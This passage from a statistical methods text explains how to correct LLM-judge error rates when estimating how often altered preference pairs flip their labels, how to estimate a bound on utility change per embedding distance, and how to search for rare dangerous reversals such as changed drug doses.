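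The formula is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way but allows for different error rates on positive and negative cases. For flips, sensitivity is the share of reversed pairs that the judge reports as reversed, and specificity is the share of unreversed pairs that the judge reports as unreversed. If p is the share reported as reversed, then

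flip rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is often called J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/J². In the example, J is 0.5. If judges erred 35% of the time, J would be 0.3 and the variance would be nearly three times as large.

With this estimator, a language model can judge a large sample while people judge a smaller one to measure the model's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its automatic judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 checked pairs. The researchers resampled both the papers and these error rates 10,000 times to get an interval that reflects the uncertainty from both.

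If only 1% of altered pairs had flipped, even a judge this good would flag about 4% of the pairs, and nearly four fifths of those flags would be false alarms. People would have to check the flagged pairs, as well as a sample of the others to find out what the judge missed.

### Where the correction can mislead

If some original labels are wrong, the 25% contradiction rate on unaltered pairs reflects both judges' errors and labelling errors. For example, judges who err 20% of the time would produce this rate if about 8% of the original labels were wrong. As long as wrongly labelled pairs flip as often as the others, the correction still gives a flip rate of 12%. But only about 82% of the copied labels would then be valid, not 88%, because the copies inherit the original mistakes.

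Wrong or disputed labels also make flips much harder to detect. Participants in Wu's study contradicted 43.9% of HH-RLHF labels. With that baseline, a flip rate of 12% would raise the contradiction rate by only 1.5 points, and detecting that increase would take about 18,000 pairs per group. It would be cheaper to have a panel relabel the original pairs first and discard those without a clear majority, but the result would then apply only to clear preferences, which are the least likely to flip.

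Judges may also make more mistakes on altered text. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues rated the clarity of altered reviews at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for unaltered ones. If judges in the example erred 29% of the time on altered pairs, the true flip rate would be under 5%, and at 31% it would be zero. For embeddings turned into text, a third group of pairs helps to separate these explanations. The researcher inverts the original embeddings of these pairs without perturbing them, so any damage to the text comes from the inverter alone.

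Flips can also go undetected when the judge's error rate varies between pairs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* explicitly assumes that its judge is equally reliable on all pairs, which is unlikely for preferences. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a judge error rate of 5% and no flips, and the other half are close, with an error rate of 45% and a flip rate of 24%. The overall flip rate is 12%, and judges contradict 25% of the unaltered labels, as before. But they contradict only 26.2% of the altered ones, so the correction gives a flip rate of 2.4% instead of 12%. Estimating the flip rate separately for close and easy pairs avoids this bias, although the close pairs then need a very large sample.

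### Measuring how quickly preferences change

The sufficient condition for copying a label depends on H, a limit on how much people's utility can change per unit of embedding distance. A developer can estimate H from real texts by generating many responses to one prompt, embedding them, and having people compare pairs that lie close together. If a share p of judges prefers one response in a pair, the utility gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Dividing this gap by the distance between the two embeddings gives a slope for that pair.

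For example, if 88% of people prefer one response to a neighbour 0.5 away, the gap is 2 and the slope is 4, so H must be at least 4. If a method moves each embedding by up to 0.2, the condition guarantees the copied label only if the original gap exceeds 2 × 4 × 0.2 = 1.6, which means that more than 83% of people preferred the winning response.

Sampling noise can make slopes look steep when they aren't. Even if people are evenly divided, ten judges will split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. A 7–3 split suggests a utility gap of 0.85, which at a distance of 0.1 gives a slope of 8.5. The closest pairs therefore need many judges. One can also group pairs by distance and estimate the spread of utility gaps within each group, after allowing for the noise.

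Morris and colleagues ran a similar test for meaning. They generated 100 altered texts at each of five minimum cosine similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each text. They chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the texts had kept their meaning. With this and other stricter limits, the success rate of the attack fell from over 80% to under 20%. But a threshold based on average ratings can still let through a text whose meaning has changed, such as one reversed by a single negation.

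The largest slope measured in a sample, once corrected for noise, is a lower bound on H, because H has to cover the steepest change anywhere in the region and the sample includes only the pairs that people judged. Typical neighbours are mostly rewordings, so this bound could be far below H.

### Looking for rare reversals

Random sampling has the same weakness when used to estimate a flip rate. If one altered pair in 1,000 contains a dangerous reversal, such as a weekly dose changed to a daily one, a random sample of 870 pairs has a 42% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains one, it would hardly affect the estimated rate.

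A targeted search starts from details that can decide a preference, such as doses, units, negations and drug names in medical replies. The researcher edits one such detail in a real response, computes how far the embedding moves, and sends the edits that stay within the radius to informed judges. The researcher can also use the reward model to find edits that barely change the reward, since these are the most likely to be invariance errors. Judges should also see harmless edits of similar length, or they may learn to expect a reversal every time.

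The share of flips found this way does not estimate the overall flip rate, because the researcher chose pairs that were likely to flip. It can help estimate that rate if the researcher knows how common each kind of change is among the augmented pairs. If dosage changes make up 1% of those pairs and reverse the preference 40% of the time, they add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall flip rate. A developer of a medical chatbot would still have good reason to reject the radius.

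A search that finds no reversals is weaker evidence. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, hand edits changed far more labels than an automated search did at the same radius. It is therefore worth having people who know the subject write some of the edits, and reporting how many edits they tried.
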